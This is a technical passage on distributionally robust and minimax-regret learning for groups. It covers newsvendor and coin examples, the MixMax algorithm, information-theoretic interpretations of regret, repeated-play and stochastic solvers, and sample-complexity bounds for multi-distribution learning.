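Fiechtner and Blanchet consider MRO most useful for losses with kinks and for larger shifts. Their example is a newsvendor who buys papers at 0.1 and sells them at 2, with demand normally distributed around 100 with a standard deviation of 10. An unsold paper costs 0.1 and a missed sale costs 1.9, so the newsvendor should order more than the average demand. From a sample of 1,000 demands, ERM gives an order of 116.60 papers, while DRO with a radius of 10 gives only 111.54. ERM's order earns more than DRO's for most of the normal distributions in the ball, and where it earns less, the difference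 is much smaller.

They also prove that computing the worst-case regret of a single decision is NP-hard for losses that are the maximum of several linear functions, even though DRO is tractable for the same losses. Regret is convex in the distribution, so the opponent must maximise a convex function, which may have many local maxima. The same difficulty arises in least squares, but Nietert and Kuhn reformulate MRO exactly as a convex problem with one extra variable. Whether MRO is practical therefore depends heavily on the loss.

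### Less protection than ERM

Kurtz and van Parys object that minimising worst-case regret can protect a learner less than ignoring the shift does. They consider where to place a hub when the risk is the average squared distance to customers whose distribution may change. The location with the smallest worst-case regret is the centre of the set of possible mean locations. In their example, this location has a higher worst-case risk than the location chosen for the predicted distribution, whatever the size of the shift.

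The same can happen in the coin example. If nine in ten training examples come from the coin group, ERM's f = 0.46 has a robust risk of about 0.25, while MRO's f = 0.3 has 0.29. MRO's risk is also higher on the training distribution, but it lowers the constant group's risk from 0.13 to 0.04. Fiechtner and Blanchet reply that the response to uncertainty should depend on how much can be gained in favourable conditions and lost in unfavourable ones. A newsvendor with cheap papers and a high margin has good reason to order more as demand becomes less certain, and when the costs are reversed, MRO gives a more cautious order.

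Kurtz and van Parys propose limiting what they call adversarial regret. For a shift of size γ, this is the robust risk of a decision minus the smallest robust risk that any decision can achieve at that γ. Their method keeps adversarial regret low at every γ simultaneously, so the learner doesn't need to know how large the shift will be. Adversarial regret compares the learner with a DRO learner who knows γ, rather than one who knows the test distribution.

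Suppose the coin group makes up a tenth of the training data and could grow to any share t of the test population. The DRO prediction for a given t is 0.1 + 0.4t, and the adversarial regret of f is (f − 0.1 − 0.4t)². Its maximum over t from 0.1 to 1 is smallest at f = 0.32, where it is 0.0324. MRO over the same range of populations also gives f = 0.32, so the two criteria agree. They disagree if the coin group starts at nine tenths and its share may move in either direction. The robust risk then always comes from the largest possible coin share, and the largest adversarial regret is minimised at f = 0.48, while MRO over all mixtures still gives f = 0.3. This is because MRO counts in full what the learner could have gained if the population had shifted towards the easy group, which adversarial regret leaves out.

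## The hardest weighting under log loss and squared loss

Evaluating the dual function at a given weighting requires the best predictor for that weighting, which usually means training a new model. *MixMax* (Thudi and Maddison, 2024) avoids this by letting the learner choose any bounded function of the input instead of the parameters of one network. For cross-entropy (log loss) and squared error, the best predictor for each weighting then has a formula. Large networks and ensembles of decision trees can approximate almost any function, so the idealised game should be close to the one we face with such models.

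### A minimax theorem for functions

The average of two functions is another function, so the class is convex. If the loss is convex in the prediction, the risk on each group is convex in f, even when it is not convex in a network's parameters. Thudi and Maddison's minimax theorem assumes that

- there are finitely many groups, whose inputs all have densities with respect to one common measure,
- predictions lie in a closed convex set and never exceed a fixed size,
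- the loss is continuous, bounded, and convex in the prediction.

Under these premises, the hardest weighting has a best response that also minimises the robust risk.

This is difficult to prove because the set of predictors may not be compact. In a compact set, every sequence has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. Suppose the inputs are numbers from 0 to 1 and the k-th predictor returns the k-th binary digit of its input. Any two of these predictors disagree on half of the inputs, so no subsequence converges under the usual measures of distance between functions. Thudi and Maddison therefore use Sion's result, which requires only one side of the game to be compact. Here that side is the simplex of weights.

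We also need a best predictor to exist. To show that one does, we can use a weaker kind of convergence, which compares only the averages of functions over regions. The binary-digit predictors converge to the constant 0.5 in this sense. Because the loss is convex, taking such a limit never raises the risk.

Cross-entropy is unbounded because it is infinite when a model gives probability zero to a label that occurs. Thudi and Maddison avoid this by assuming that every label has at least some small probability at every input, and by restricting the predictions in the same way.

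### The best response to a mixture

A learner who may choose any function can choose the prediction at each input separately. Let dᵢ(x) be the density of the inputs in group i. By Bayes' rule, an example from the mixture with input x belongs to group i with probability

qᵢ(x) = qᵢdᵢ(x) / [q₁d₁(x) + … + qₘdₘ(x)].

For example, if two hospitals have equal weight but one sees a certain kind of patient three times as often, such a patient comes from that hospital with probability 0.75. The mixture's label probabilities at x are the average of the groups' label probabilities under these weights. Let π(y) be the resulting probability of label y. A prediction that gives label y the probability f(y) then has expected cross-entropy

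−Σ π(y) log f(y) = H(π) + KL(π‖f).

Here H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y) is the entropy, which measures how uncertain the label is. The KL divergence is zero only when f = π, so the best response is to predict the mixture's own label probabilities. For squared error, the corresponding identity is

E[(y − f)²] = Var(y) + (f − E[y])²,

so the best response is the mixture's conditional mean, the average label at x.

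The dual function is the loss that remains after the best response. It is the label's conditional entropy under cross-entropy and its conditional variance under squared error, averaged over the inputs in both cases. Like every dual function, both are concave in the weights. In the example of the constant and the coin, which has no inputs, D(q) = 0.16q(1 − q) + 0.25q is the variance of the mixed population.

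Since each identity has only one minimiser, Thudi and Maddison conclude that any best response to the hardest weighting is robust. This was not true for zero-one error. The exception is when the hardest weighting gives zero weight to a group with inputs that no other group has, as in the earlier example where the input revealed the group.

### Maximum entropy

When there are no inputs, the hardest weighting under log loss gives the mixture with the highest entropy. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, treat this as a case of a general result, which they trace to Topsøe in 1979. Under broad conditions, the highest-entropy distribution in a closed convex set is also the forecast with the smallest worst-case log loss over that set.

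Their argument is easy to follow when the set contains every distribution with a given mean. Suppose a quantity can be −1, 0 or 1, and we know only that its mean is 3/7. The maximum-entropy distribution gives these outcomes probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Used as a forecast, it has log losses of 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits on the three outcomes (we use base-2 logarithms from here on). The loss falls by exactly one bit each time the outcome rises by one, so the expected loss depends only on the mean and is 1.38 bits under every distribution in the set. Any other forecast has a higher expected loss under the maximum-entropy distribution, and so a higher worst case.

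Grünwald and Dawid extend the idea to other losses by defining a generalised entropy, the smallest expected loss any decision can achieve under a distribution. For our groups, this is the dual function. For zero-one error without inputs, it is one minus the probability of the most likely label. They neither recommend nor criticise the maximum entropy principle, and they note that minimax methods have their own problems. One is sensitivity to noise, which our second example shows under log loss.

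### Two groups and two labels

In this example, group 1 always has label 1, and group 2 has label 0 or 1 according to a fair coin. There are no inputs, and the learner predicts a probability p for label 1. The risks in bits are

R₁(p) = −log₂ p,
R₂(p) = −½ log₂ p − ½ log₂(1 − p).

With weight q on the coin group, label 1 has probability 1 − q/2 in the mixture, so the best response is p = 1 − q/2. The dual function is the entropy of the label in this mixture, which rises from 0 at q = 0 to 1 bit at q = 1. The hardest weighting is therefore q = 1, so DRO predicts p = 0.5 and has a risk of 1 bit on both groups.

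For regret, the baselines are 0 bits on group 1 and 1 bit on group 2. The two regrets are equal when −log₂ p = −½ log₂[4p(1 − p)], which gives p² = 4p(1 − p), so p = 0.8. Both regrets are then 0.322 bits. Setting 1 − q/2 = 0.8 gives q = 0.4, so the hardest weighting for regret puts 0.4 on group 2.

| p | Method | R₁(p) | R₂(p) | Regret on group 1 | Regret on group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | ERM, nine in ten from group 1 | 0.074 | 2.198 | 0.074 | 1.198 |
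| 0.8 | MRO | 0.322 | 1.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| 0.75 | Equal weights | 0.415 | 1.208 | 0.415 | 0.208 |
| 0.5 | DRO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Moving from p = 0.8 to p = 0.5 lowers the coin group's loss by 0.322 bits and raises group 1's loss by 0.678 bits. It also doesn't reduce the number of mistakes. At p = 0.8 the natural decision is to answer 1, which is always right on group 1 and right half the time on the coin group, and no rule does better on either group. At p = 0.5 the forecast gives no reason to prefer either label.

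### Regret as information about the group

The regret solution has an interpretation in information theory. Suppose that all groups have the same distribution of inputs. The cross-entropy regret of f on group i is then KL(Pᵢ‖P_f), where P_f combines those inputs with the label probabilities that f predicts. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) derives the smallest worst-case regret in three steps:

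min over f of max over i of KL(Pᵢ‖P_f)
= min over f of max over q of Σ qᵢ KL(Pᵢ‖P_f)
= max over q of min over f of Σ qᵢ KL(Pᵢ‖P_f)
= max over q of Σ qᵢ KL(Pᵢ‖P_q).

The first equality holds because an average never exceeds its largest term, and the second is the minimax theorem. The third uses the best response, which makes P_f equal to the mixture P_q. The final sum is the mutual information between the group and the example, which is the average number of bits of information that one labelled example provides about its group. Because the inputs have the same distribution in every group, all of this information comes from the label.

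Suppose a sender communicates only by choosing a group, and a receiver sees one labelled example from it. The capacity of this channel is the largest mutual information over all weightings, and it equals the smallest worst-case regret by the redundancy-capacity theorem. Groups that are hard to tell apart conflict little, so one predictor can do well on all of them.

In the two-label example, the label's entropy at q = 0.4 is 0.722 bits. If the group is known, the entropy is 1 bit with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, or 0.4 bits on average. The difference is log₂(5/4) ≈ 0.322 bits, the regret found above. An example in *Minimax Rényi Redundancy* (2017) has the same capacity.

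The theorem comes from data compression, where log loss is the length of a code and regret is the number of extra bits from designing it for the wrong source. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) credits Gallager and Ryabko with the classical result and Haussler with extending it to infinite sample spaces. The paper's proof also uses Sion's theorem. It keeps the divergences finite by first mixing every prediction with a small amount of the uniform distribution, then lets that amount shrink to zero. This covers cases like our group 1, where one label never occurs. The paper calls the optimal prediction the centre of the family of distributions and the capacity the family's radius, since every group with positive weight is equally far from the centre.

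With m groups, the radius is at most log₂ m bits, because a mixture that weights the groups equally gives every label at least 1/m of its probability in any one group. With two groups the limit is one bit, which is reached only if the label always reveals the group. *Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* (2013) also cites a stronger theorem by Merhav and Feder. According to the paper, the code that minimises worst-case redundancy is also close to the best possible for most other sources.

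If the groups have different inputs, the hardest weighting maximises the information that the label adds about the group once we know the input. If the input completely determines the group, the label adds nothing, and the regret can be zero on every group.

Grünwald and Dawid prove a version of the theorem for general losses. The hardest weighting then maximises the expected reduction in loss from learning which group an example comes from. For squared error without inputs, this reduction is the variance between the group means, which is 0.16q(1 − q) for the constant and the coin.

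### The MixMax algorithm

*Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that bounding channel capacity analytically may not be feasible for complex problems. But finding the hardest weighting of a few groups only requires maximising a concave function of a few numbers. MixMax does this for worst-case risk.

1. Train a separate model fᵢ on each group. If the groups' inputs differ, also estimate the densities dᵢ.
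2. Start with equal weights.
3. Combine the models into f_q(x) = q₁(x)f₁(x) + … + qₘ(x)fₘ(x). If the inputs have the same distribution in every group, qᵢ(x) is just qᵢ.
4. Compute the average loss of f_q on each group's data, and average these losses with the weights q. This estimates D(q).
5. Compute the gradient of that estimate with respect to the weights. Multiply each weight by exp(step size · its gradient), then rescale the weights to sum to one.
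6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds.
7. Train a new model on the data with the final weights, or use the combined model f_q as it is.

With exact group models, weight moves towards the group with the higher risk. In the two-label example, equal weights give p = 0.75 and risks of 0.415 and 1.208 bits. With a step size of 1, the weight on the coin group rises from 0.5 to 0.69, then to 0.78, and eventually approaches 1. Subtracting each group model's own loss, here 0 and 1 bits, from the group's risk would give the regret version. The first step would then lower the coin group's weight from 0.5 to 0.45, towards the regret solution of 0.4.

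Training the group models takes about as much computation as training one model on all the data, and trying a new weighting requires no further training. The method also works with models that have no fixed set of parameters to adjust by gradient steps. Thudi and Maddison apply it to XGBoost, a widely used program that builds ensembles of decision trees. They know of no earlier group DRO method for XGBoost except balancing the groups.

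### What the experiments found

Thudi and Maddison first tested two groups with mirror-image relations between input and label. Label 1 has probability 0.5 + 0.5cos(πx) in group 1 and 0.5 − 0.5cos(πx) in group 2. MixMax returned random guessing, which is the robust solution in this case. When they shifted the second curve so that no mixture gave random guessing at every input, MixMax returned a mixture that was closer to random guessing than either group.

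Their second test used three randomly generated Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the previous one. The groups were sequences of one to ten symbols from each chain, with 800 training sequences per length. The group models were small transformers, the type of network behind language models. To judge the weights separately from the training, Thudi and Maddison computed the exact best predictor for each method's mixture and measured its loss on the worst chain. Over 15 trials, the average loss was lowest with MixMax's weights at every level of similarity between the chains, and their advantage grew as the chains became less alike. The weights from the group DRO algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues did about as well as equal weights.

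Group DRO is meant to produce a trained model, so its final weights are a poor test of it. But MixMax's combination of three transformers also had a lower worst-chain loss than group DRO's trained model, with similar computation. For every method, Thudi and Maddison chose the training settings with the lowest test loss, so the absolute results are probably somewhat optimistic.

The third test used XGBoost on two sets of tables. One contained income data from ten US states, grouped by race or sex. The other contained the annotations of CelebA, where the task was to predict whether annotators had called a face attractive and the groups depended on whether they had called it young or pale-skinned. Thudi and Maddison also removed features to make the groups conflict more. These are some of the worst-group accuracies, averaged over five random splits of the data:

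| Data and groups | Features | Separate model per group | Balanced | MixMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, race | all | 79.1% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| Income, race | 1 | 60.0% | 53.7% | 53.7% |
| Income, sex | 1 | 62.8% | 56.5% | 58.1% |
| CelebA, young | 10 | 68.3% | 62.5% | 64.8% |
| CelebA, young | 5 | 63.4% | 53.8% | 57.0% |
| CelebA, pale skin | 5 | 62.4% | 59.5% | 59.4% |

MixMax had the higher average in seven of the twelve settings, balancing had it in three, by at most 0.2 points, and two were tied. MixMax's gains tended to be larger where separate models outperformed the balanced one by more (correlation 0.79). But separate models use the group label at test time, so a single predictor may be unable to close that gap.

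In two settings, income grouped by race with one feature and CelebA grouped by youth with five, the balanced model's worst-group cross-entropy was about 0.71 (using natural logarithms). Always predicting 50% gives 0.693, so the balanced model did worse on its worst group than a constant prediction. MixMax lowered the loss to 0.688 on income and 0.670 on CelebA, though its accuracy on income was still no better than the balanced model's.

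### Where the guarantee weakens

The formulas hold only if the model class contains the best response to the mixture. Suppose that inputs A and B are equally common in each of two groups. The target is 0 at A and 1 at B in group 1, and 0.8 at both in group 2. If any function is allowed, the hardest weighting under squared error is q = 0.5, and the robust predictor is 0.4 at A and 0.9 at B. If only constants are allowed, the robust predictor is 0.5, with a worst-case risk of 0.25, and the hardest weighting is entirely on group 1, because no constant can fit both of its values. Keeping q = 0.5 would give the constant 0.65, with a worst-case risk of 0.2725.

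Guo and colleagues face this problem with their linear model for cross-entropy, because an average of two logistic models is usually not a logistic model. They have no formula for the best response, so they solve the min-max problem directly, using a gradient method that updates the predictor and the weights. This method should be less necessary with more flexible models. Thudi, Rovers and colleagues (2025), in *MixMin*, extend the approach to choosing the best data mixture for a given downstream objective. They observe that choosing the mixture becomes a convex problem as the model class grows.

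Small groups give poor models, whose errors also distort the estimate of D(q). In the income data with all features, the separate models had a worst-group accuracy of 79.1%, against 80.0% for one balanced model. The difference is within the variation between trials, but the best possible group models could not do worse than a shared one. Thudi and Maddison leave the gradient bias caused by these errors to future work. When samples were scarce in the Markov-chain experiments, using the same data to train the models and choose the weights worked better than splitting the data. This may not hold for large networks that memorise their training labels.

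Covariate shift also requires estimating the densities dᵢ(x), which is hard when the input has many dimensions. Thudi and Maddison call this the main technical limitation of MixMax. It may explain why the combined model did worse than a retrained one in most of the table experiments. For instance, with all features and groups by sex, worst-group accuracy was 76.6% for the combined model and 81.1% for the retrained one. The combined model uses the estimated densities for every prediction, while the retrained one depends on them only through the weights. The problem does not arise for a model that generates text without a prompt, because there are no inputs.

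When unlabelled data from the target are available, the learner can instead keep the target's inputs fixed, as Guo and colleagues do. They simulated two sources and a target whose inputs differed from both, and varied the first source's share of the training data from 10% to 90%. Their method had a lower worst-case risk than both group DRO and ERM at every share. But they measured that risk over their own uncertainty set, while group DRO minimises worst-case risk over a different set, in which the target's inputs are also a mixture of the sources' inputs.

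## Finding the saddle point by repeated play, and the data it needs

MixMax relies on a formula for the best response. A learner without such a formula can still solve the game by playing it repeatedly. After each round, the opponent shifts its weights slightly and the learner retrains. The averages of their choices approach a saddle point.

### From online regret to the duality gap

Suppose there are m groups whose risks lie between 0 and 1. In round t the opponent announces a weighting qₜ, starting with equal weights. The learner runs ERM on the data weighted by qₜ to get a best response fₜ. The opponent then updates its weights as in MixMax, multiplying each group i's weight by exp(η · Rᵢ(fₜ)) for a step size η and rescaling. This rule is called exponential weights, or Hedge.

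The opponent wants high risks, so its online regret is the total risk of the best single group in hindsight minus the total weighted risk it actually obtained. To bound it, leave the weights unscaled and start each at 1. For η ≤ 1, a round multiplies their sum by at most exp(η · R(fₜ, qₜ) + η²), because eˣ ≤ 1 + x + x² for x between 0 and 1. After T rounds, the sum is therefore at most

m · exp(η · [R(f₁, q₁) + … + R(f_T, q_T)] + η²T).

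The sum is also at least the weight of any one group i, which is exp(η · [Rᵢ(f₁) + … + Rᵢ(f_T)]). Taking logarithms and dividing by η shows that the online regret is at most (ln m)/η + ηT. With η = √(ln m / T), this bound equals 2√(T ln m), so the average regret per round is at most 2√(ln m / T), which tends to zero as T grows.

Now let f̄ and q̄ be the averages of the predictors and the weightings over the T rounds. If the class and the risks are convex, four steps connect the average online regret to the duality gap:

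1. The robust risk of f̄ is at most the largest average risk of any group over the rounds, by convexity.
2. That is at most the average of R(fₜ, qₜ) plus the opponent's average online regret, by the definition of online regret.
3. Since fₜ is a best response, R(fₜ, qₜ) equals D(qₜ), the dual function at qₜ.
4. The average of D(qₜ) is at most D(q̄), because D is concave.

So the robust risk of f̄ exceeds D(q̄) by at most the average online regret. By weak duality, the smallest possible robust risk lies between D(q̄) and the robust risk of f̄, so the robust risk of f̄ exceeds the smallest possible by at most the same amount. Agarwal and Zhang credit this way of solving games to Freund and Schapire's 1996 work. If the learner also uses an online algorithm instead of an exact best response, the bound grows by the learner's own average online regret.

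### Three rounds with the coin

In the original coin example, with noise 0.25, the best response to a weight q on the coin group is f = 0.1 + 0.4q. The table uses a step size of 10, which is larger than the proof allows but makes the changes visible.

| Round | q | f | R₁(f) | R₂(f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.040 | 0.290 |
| 2 | 0.924 | 0.470 | 0.137 | 0.251 |
| 3 | 0.974 | 0.490 | 0.152 | 0.250 |
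| Average of q and f | 0.800 | 0.420 | 0.102 | 0.256 |

The averages give an upper bound of 0.256 and a lower bound of D(0.8) = 0.226 on the smallest robust risk, which is 0.25. The gap between the bounds is 0.031, and the opponent's average online regret is 0.045. In the low-noise version, the same three rounds give q = 0.50, 0.69 and 0.73, approaching the hardest weighting of 0.75.

The general bound is much looser and, for two groups, guarantees a gap of 0.01 only after about 28,000 rounds. The last predictor in the table is better than the average because the first round pulls the average down, but the last predictor is not better in every game.

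### The update for worst-case regret

Agarwal and Zhang use the same dynamics for MRO. Their opponent chooses from a finite list W of weightings, which may be groups or other reweightings of the examples. Write R̂_w for the empirical risk under the weighting w, and R̂_w\* for the smallest value of R̂_w over the class. The opponent keeps a probability ρ(w) for each weighting. In each round,

fₜ minimises the average of R̂_w(f) under ρₜ,
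ρₜ₊₁(w) is proportional to ρₜ(w) · exp(η · [R̂_w(fₜ) − R̂_w\*]).

The learner's step is ordinary weighted ERM, because the baselines do not depend on f. Computing the baselines takes one further ERM run per weighting, before the game begins. With losses between 0 and 1, example weights of at most B, and η = √(ln|W| / (B²T)), the average online regret is at most

2B√(ln|W| / T).

In the coin example with equal starting weights, the first best response is f = 0.3. Both groups then have a regret of 0.04, so the weights stay equal and repeated play reaches the MRO solution after one round.

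The number of rounds depends on the size of the list only through its logarithm, but every round evaluates every weighting, so the computation per round grows in proportion to |W|. Agarwal and Zhang suggest T = n² rounds, which keeps the optimisation error below even their fastest statistical rate. For the 4,795 Waterbirds images, that would mean about 23 million ERM runs. Matching their slower general rate takes only about n rounds, which is still far too many if each run trains a large network.

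### Why the guarantee is for an average

The first of the four steps uses convexity to replace the predictors f₁, …, f_T with their average. Without convexity, the guarantee applies to a learner who picks one of these predictors at random.

In the earlier example, the learner may choose only f = 0.3 or f = 0.6. If the opponent updates on regret with a step size of 1, the learner plays f = 0.3 for 65 rounds, while the weight on the coin group rises past 7/8. In round 66 it switches to f = 0.6. This gives the constant group a regret of 0.21, seven times the 0.03 that each earlier round gave the coin group, so one round cancels the effect of seven. From then on, the learner plays f = 0.3 in seven of every eight rounds and f = 0.6 in the other. It never settles on one predictor, but its long-run frequencies of 7/8 and 1/8 match the best randomised strategy. If it stops just after a round with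 f = 0.6 and keeps only that predictor, its worst-case regret is 0.21.

Agarwal and Zhang's Proposition 12 misses the distinction between the largest average regret and the average of each predictor's largest regret. It claims that the second quantity is at most 2B√(ln|W| / T), which tends to zero. In this example the second quantity tends to 0.0525, the expected regret found earlier for an opponent who sees the draw. The proof in their appendix adds the value of the game for a single predictor, here 0.03, but the bound is still too small. The argument from online regret supports a weaker statement, in which the opponent must choose before the draw:

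max over w of the average regret of f₁, …, f_T ≤ value of the game for a randomising learner + 2B√(ln|W| / T).

For the example, this gives the correct limit of 0.02625.

### Turning many predictors into one

In the convex case the learner can use the average prediction. For linear models the average is another linear model, so the learner doesn't need to store the individual models. For deep networks the average is an ensemble of T networks, which takes a lot of compute to run.

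The learner can reduce the number of predictors to m, the number of groups, without increasing the largest measured group risk. It measures the risk of every predictor on every group, then solves a linear program for the predictor probabilities that minimise the largest expected group risk. This program always has an optimal solution that uses at most m predictors. With four groups, for example, the learner needs at most four networks, however many rounds the game lasted.

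Replacing the m predictors with a single one can increase the worst-case risk. Suppose the randomised learner has an expected risk of at most V on each group. The expected sum of the m group risks is then at most mV, so at least one predictor has a sum of at most mV, and its risk on the worst group is no larger than that. The factor m can't be improved in general. In the earlier table of predictors A, B and C, weighted ERM never chooses C. Mixing A and B equally gives a risk of 0.5 on both groups, while either one alone has a worst-case risk of 1, twice as much.

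For classification, a majority vote is another option. The vote is wrong only when at least half of the predictors are wrong, so its error rate on each group is at most twice the randomised classifier's. For example, if the randomised classifier's error rate is 5%, the vote's is at most 10%. The bound is useless once the randomised classifier's error rate reaches 50%.

### When the best response is only approximate

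ERM on a non-convex problem may not find the best predictor. Suppose it always returns one whose weighted risk is at most α times the smallest possible. Steps 2 and 3 of the argument still work with D(qₜ) multiplied by α, and we get

largest average group risk ≤ α · V + average online regret,

where V is now the best value a randomising learner can achieve. An approximate solver for ordinary weighted risk therefore gives an equally approximate solver for robust risk, even when neither the class nor the risks are convex. If the error is at most δ in absolute terms, the first term is V + δ instead.

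The multiplicative version is much less useful for regret. In the two-predictor example, the weighted risk at the hardest weighting is about 0.26, so a 10% error is about 0.026, which is as large as the value of the regret game. Absolute errors carry over to regret unchanged. Both kinds of guarantee require knowing how accurate the solver is, and no general theorem gives a useful α for neural networks.

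Another approach looks for a stationary point of the game, where neither player can gain to first order by a small move, instead of computing best responses. Khan and Xu (2026), in *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems*, give an algorithm that finds approximate stationary points. It takes small gradient steps for both players and reuses earlier gradients to reduce noise. In the smooth case, how much computation or data it needs depends on a condition on the opponent's side with an exponent between 0 and 1. Group DRO meets this condition with exponent 1 because its payoff is linear in the weights. The algorithm then needs on the order of √N/ε⁴ gradient evaluations for N training examples, or 1/ε⁶ fresh examples, to bring the players' gradients down to size ε.

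A stationary point may be a poor solution, but in the earlier tanh example the only stationary point is the robust choice, θ = 0 with equal weights, which repeated best responses jump over. No other point is stationary because, to the right of zero, the opponent puts all its weight on group 1, whose risk the learner can lower by moving left, and the reverse holds to the left of zero.

### One example at a time

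Retraining in every round is too slow for large datasets. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, replace the best response with a single gradient step. In each round they draw one example from every group, then

- move the model's parameters a small step against the weighted average of the m loss gradients, with weights q,
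- multiply each qᵢ by exp(η · loss on the example from group i) and rescale.

At the end they average the parameters and the weights over all rounds. If the loss is convex in the parameters and lies between 0 and 1, the expected duality gap is at most

2√(10(D²G² + ln m) / T),

where D measures the size of the parameter set and G bounds the gradients. With D = G = 1 and four groups, this guarantees an expected gap of 0.1 after about 9,500 rounds, or 38,000 examples. For fixed D and G, the number of examples needed for an error of ε grows as m(ln m)/ε². Zhang and colleagues compare this with a known lower bound of order m/ε², so only the logarithm is left to improve.

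The group DRO algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues uses one example per round instead of m. In the version that Zhang and colleagues analyse, it picks a group uniformly at random and multiplies that group's loss by m, so the estimates are correct on average. This also makes the estimates up to m times as large, and the resulting bound is m²(ln m)/ε² examples. For ten groups, that is ten times the bound for sampling every group in each round.

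Zhang and colleagues avoid the extra factor by drawing the group from the current weighting q. The gradient for the learner is then correct on average without any rescaling. The opponent, however, sees the loss of only one group per round, like a gambler who learns the payout only of the slot machine he has just played. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem. The opponent estimates the shortfall of the drawn group as

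(1 − loss) / (qᵢ + γ),

sets the estimate for every other group to zero, and shrinks weights according to these estimates. Without the small constant γ the estimate would be correct on average but could be enormous. If a group with weight 0.01 has a loss of 0.2, its estimated shortfall is 80, and γ = 0.01 halves that to 40. A slight bias is thus the price of much less noise.

Two earlier attempts at this improvement had errors in their proofs, according to Zhang and colleagues. Haghtalab and colleagues (2022) drew one example from each group and reused the set for m rounds. After two rounds, the predictor depends on those examples, so its loss on them is a biased estimate of its risk. They changed the method in 2023 after Zhang and colleagues pointed this out. Soma and colleagues (2022) bounded the learner's result against any opponent fixed in advance, but the worst group isn't fixed in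 advance because it depends on which predictor the algorithm returns.

### Baselines that improve during the game

A stochastic method for MRO also has to estimate the baselines. Zhang and colleagues, who study worst-case regret under the name minimax excess risk, first consider a method with three stages. They train a separate model on each group with T examples, estimate each model's risk with T fresh examples, and then play the game for T rounds with these estimates as baselines. Each stage has an error of order √(ln m / T), so the total error has the same order. The method uses 3mT examples in all. The second stage is optional because the opponent can instead subtract the group model's loss from the current model's loss on the same example.

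Their second algorithm, described earlier, trains the group models alongside the shared model and can therefore stop at any time. The early baselines are poor, but they weaken the guarantee only by logarithmic factors. Up to logarithms, a group model's excess risk after t rounds is about 1/√t, which averages to about 2/√T over T rounds. This is the same order as the error of the game itself.

Maintaining m extra models takes a lot of resources when there are many groups. To reduce this burden, Zhang and colleagues suggest using a single reference model as the baseline for all groups, such as the one with the smallest average risk. But if that model comes from the same class as the shared model, playing the game cannot improve on it, because by Słowik and Bottou's weaker converse it already solves the calibrated problem with its own risks as offsets. Such a baseline is useful only if the reference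 minimises a different objective, comes from a different class, or is imperfectly trained.

### Fewer steps for least squares

Repeated play needs about 1/ε² rounds, so halving the error takes four times as many. For linear regression with squared error and a fixed dataset, Manoj and Patel (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights*, reduce this to about

min(r, m)^(1/3) / ε^(2/3)

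steps, where r is the rank of the stacked input data, which never exceeds the number of coefficients. Each step solves one linear system, much like fitting a weighted least-squares regression. The result is within a factor 1 + ε of the smallest possible worst-group error, measured as a root mean square.

The standard alternative is an interior-point method, which needs computation that grows with √m but only logarithmically with 1/ε. Manoj and Patel note that listing every group k times would multiply the interior-point bound by √k without changing the problem, whereas their bound stops growing once m exceeds r. When the rank is high, their method is better at moderate accuracy, with ε above about m^(−1/4), or 10% for 10,000 groups. These comparisons leave out logarithmic factors, which appear to a high power in their theorem, so the practical advantage may be smaller.

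They also solve a family of problems between ERM and DRO, which minimise the sum of the p-th powers of the groups' root-mean-square errors. Setting p = 2 minimises the average squared error over groups, while a very large p in effect minimises the worst group's error. With m groups, setting p = log₂ m (10 for 1,024 groups) is enough to keep the solution's worst-group error to at most twice the smallest possible.

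### Why the cost of data can be additive

A cautious learner might first collect enough examples from every group to estimate the risk of every predictor in the class. For classifiers, the usual measure of the size of a class is its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Estimating all the risks to within ε requires on the order of d/ε² examples per group, or md/ε² across all m groups.

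Repeated play with sampling on demand avoids this product. In the bandit version, the learner's online regret is of order DG√T, whatever the number of groups, because the learner needs only one gradient from the current mixture in each round. The opponent's is of order √(mT ln m), whatever the complexity of the class, because the opponent only has to compare m groups. Dividing by T and requiring each term to be at most ε gives about

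(D²G² + m ln m) / ε²

examples. Sampling all groups in every round costs m(D²G² + ln m)/ε² instead. With D²G² = 100 and m = 100, the two numerators are about 560 and 10,460. So the learner shares the cost of finding a good predictor between the groups, and each additional group costs only what it takes to check the predictors that come up in play.

In computer science this line of work is called multi-distribution learning. Manoj and Patel trace it to Blum, Haghtalab, Procaccia and Qiao (2017), who asked for a small error on every distribution with high probability. For classifiers with VC dimension d, Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán (2024), in *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, report that later work established the optimal order as

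(d + m) / ε².

With d = 1,000, m = 50 and ε = 0.1, this is 105,000 examples instead of 5 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. For convex losses, the corresponding lower bound is (D²G² + m)/ε².

The saving in data is possible only if the learner can choose where the next example comes from. A company that pays annotators can ask for more text in one dialect, but a hospital that has seen 56 patients with a rare condition can't collect more cases on demand.

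### Ignoring groups that are clearly not the worst

The lower bound comes from problems in which all the groups have nearly equal risks. In practice, some groups may be so easy that they are never close to the worst. Nguyen and colleagues call a problem (λ, β)-sparse if, for every predictor, some set of at most β groups has risks at least λ higher than all the other groups. The opponent then needs to consider only the groups in that set, though the set may change from one round to the next.

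For a model with k parameters, their algorithm needs roughly

km/λ² + (D²G² + β)/ε²

examples, again without logarithms. The first term pays for an initial sample from every group, large enough to tell the two sets apart for any predictor. Suppose there are 1,000 groups, with k = 10, D²G² = 10, β = 5, λ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01. The two terms are then 250,000 and 150,000, compared with 10.1 million for the general method. With 1,000 parameters instead of 10, the first term alone would be 25 million. Nguyen and colleagues also give a version whose bound does not depend on the number of parameters when ε is much smaller than λ, and one that doesn't have to know λ in advance.

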